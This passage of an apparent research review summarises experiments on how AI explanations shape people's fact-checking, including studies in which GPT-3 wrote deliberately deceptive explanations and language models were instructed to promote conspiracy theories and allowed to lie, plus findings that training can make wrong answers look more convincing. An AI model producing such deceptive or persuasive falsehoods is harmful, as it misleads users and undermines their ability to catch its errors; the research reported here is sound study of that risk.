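| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people judged 74% correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

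DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 political headlines on 2,159 Americans. They measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, but ChatGPT's had no significant effect.

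The cause was probably ChatGPT's verdicts more than its prose. It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four of them false and was unsure about the other 13. Human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though two headlines are very few to generalise from. Participants who read ChatGPT's fact-checks also knew their source, while those who read the human ones were not told theirs, so the label may account for part of the difference.

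Professionals rarely take part in such experiments, but a 2024 study by Vera Schmitt and colleagues included both laypeople and journalists. According to Warren and colleagues, the study found that written explanations helped people detect untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists, but could also lead to overreliance.

### Deceptive explanations

An explanation can also be deliberately wrong. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements. They asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Some people received only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also received an explanation.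 About half of the feedback was deceptive.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label therefore accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Deceptive explanations misled people slightly more easily when they considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline.

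Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings, because someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move in that direction.

For false headlines, deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less persuasive when their reasons did not imply their verdict. One false headline announced that Planned Parenthood would hold an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. A careful reader could notice that the tour, even if real, would not make the headline true. By contrast, the claim about *Peppa Pig* would follow from the invented Harvard study if the study existed.

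Conversations can mislead people too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, they found that arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them.

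Other results were more encouraging. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for the conspiracy did, and later corrections reversed the effect of those arguments. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for the conspiracy hardly affected them. A fixed paragraph under a verdict would probably have smaller effects in both directions, because it can't respond to a person's doubts as a conversation can.

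### Arguments for and against a verdict

Contrastive explanations, which present arguments on both sides, are one remedy for overreliance. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, they raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims that the ordinary explanation got right.

The loss came from persuasive arguments for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, but the argument for it wrongly cited Wikipedia as ranking him third, and some readers believed it. In 42% of the comments explaining their decisions, participants said they had compared the strength of the two sides. In another 27%, both sides had reached the same answer even though ChatGPT had been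 instructed to argue opposite sides, so participants adopted that answer.

On these figures, contrastive explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the system were wrong more than 40% of the time, because they raise accuracy by 21 points on wrong verdicts and lower it by 14 points on right ones. Few organisations would use a system that is wrong that often. But a fact-checker who considers publishing a false verdict much worse than spending an extra hour on a true one would accept the loss at a lower error rate.

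Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea on people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
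|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues say no other condition showed this pattern, but in their figures the summary of the reasoning also showed it, though more weakly. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

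Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest and the full reasoning lowest, even though the reasoning came from the model that produced the answer and the argument was written afterwards by a different model. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

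### Error verifiability

A developer cannot run an experiment with hundreds of people for every new model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* offers a cheaper way to measure error verifiability, which is how well an explanation (a "justification" in the paper) lets someone tell whether an answer is right.

A rater judges each answer without the explanation, and then the same or another rater judges it with the explanation. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the explanation was correct. For each group, *v* is the share of correct judgements with the explanation. The measure is the plain average:

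v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) ÷ 4

Here TP stands for right answers that the rater accepted without the explanation, FN for right answers the rater rejected, TN for wrong answers the rater rejected and FP for wrong answers the rater accepted. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted (TP) | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |
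| Right but rejected (FN) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Wrong but accepted (FP) | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The rater is correct on 88 of 100 answers, but v_bal is only (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20) ÷ 4, or about 0.64, because the explanations did little to expose the wrong answers. If the explanations persuaded the rater to accept every answer, v_bal would be 0.5, even though the rater's accuracy would be 90%. Empty explanations that left every judgement unchanged would also score 0.5.

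The researchers applied the measure to seven models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using language models as raters. More accurate models tended to score lower. Training explains part of this. During training, one small model, Tulu 3.1, gained 56 percentage points in accuracy on school arithmetic, but its v_bal hardly changed. One late stage, which trains the model on pairs of answers marked as better and worse, reduced the score for wrong answers that had looked right from 0.72 to 0.60. A likely reason is that this stage makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes signs of error.

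Rewriting explanations in a simpler, more formal or more structured style did not consistently help. Nor did adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least confident about, because its confidence did not show which answers were wrong. Two methods that brought in new information did help:

- For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several alternative solutions and marked where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08.
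- For general knowledge, a stronger model checked each factual statement and marked the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

The gain on general knowledge is less useful than it seems, because a developer with a stronger model could use it to answer the question directly. A fact-checking system could do something similar without a stronger model by comparing each sentence of its explanation with the cited source.

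The evidence linking this measure to human judgement is limited. In a check with 19 students and 40 mathematics problems, the raters agreed moderately with the students (chance-corrected agreement of 0.50). The students judged 84% of answers correctly without explanations and 81% with them. Nobody made the same comparison for factual questions, which are closer to fact-checking. The measure also needs a settled right answer, and reasonable people may disagree about the answer for claims like the windmill one.

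### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. In the windmill experiment, people without an explanation still saw the verdict and its percentage. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, the comparison group saw only the claim, so the 35% accuracy reflects the combined effect of a wrong verdict and a wrong explanation. If most of the harm comes from the verdict, as the results of Danry and colleagues suggest, both findings can be true, because a wrong verdict misleads people and explaining it may add too little harm for a study of 208 people to detect.

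Access to evidence probably matters too, but it is not enough on its own. The ChatGPT participants who had both the explanation and the passages still judged only 43% of claims correctly when the explanation was wrong. They had ten passages averaging 188 words each, whereas the windmill participants had two short extracts, which are much easier to compare with an explanation.

The options also differed. If the only choices are "true" and "false", someone who is unsure about a claim has to guess, and is likely to guess what the system recommended. The windmill participants could ask for more research instead, which had no downside for them. A fact-checker with a deadline would find that choice harder to make, and might use wrong predictions more than 36% of the time.

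Finally, the systems were wrong at different rates. Half of the verdicts in the windmill experiment were wrong, compared with 22% of ChatGPT's. Attentive participants could have become suspicious after finding a few wrong verdicts. Users of a system that is wrong once in fifty claims would have much less reason to keep checking, so overreliance might increase as systems improve, even while the total number of errors falls. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

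### Requirements that improve judgement

Verifiability has the best support, at least in the narrow sense of giving readers the evidence. In the ChatGPT experiment, Wikipedia passages raised accuracy overall without the sharp fall in accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found something similar when people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked faster with a tool that retrieved relevant passages than with the full document, and did about as well. They were also quick with a language model's explanation, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

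A list of sources may help even if people seldom open them. Warren and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim's team had selected good sources, so the experiment doesn't show that poor ones would have the same effect. None of these experiments tested replicability by giving readers the search terms and the steps that led to the evidence.

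Other requirements have clearer effects on satisfaction or speed than on accuracy. People rated uncertainty explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but did not use the system's predictions more wisely. Short explanations saved time, which helps people who would otherwise check nothing, but a wrong explanation can be read just as quickly. None of the experiments varied faithfulness, timing or correction while keeping the rest of the explanation the same.

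Coherence is a special case because it can make people's judgements worse. When Si and colleagues asked people why they had rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. One explanation said that a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave facts showing that it was true. A developer who trained the model to remove such contradictions without improving its verdicts would leave readers with fewer ways to catch mistakes. When an explanation contradicts itself, it would be safer to recheck the verdict before rewriting the explanation.
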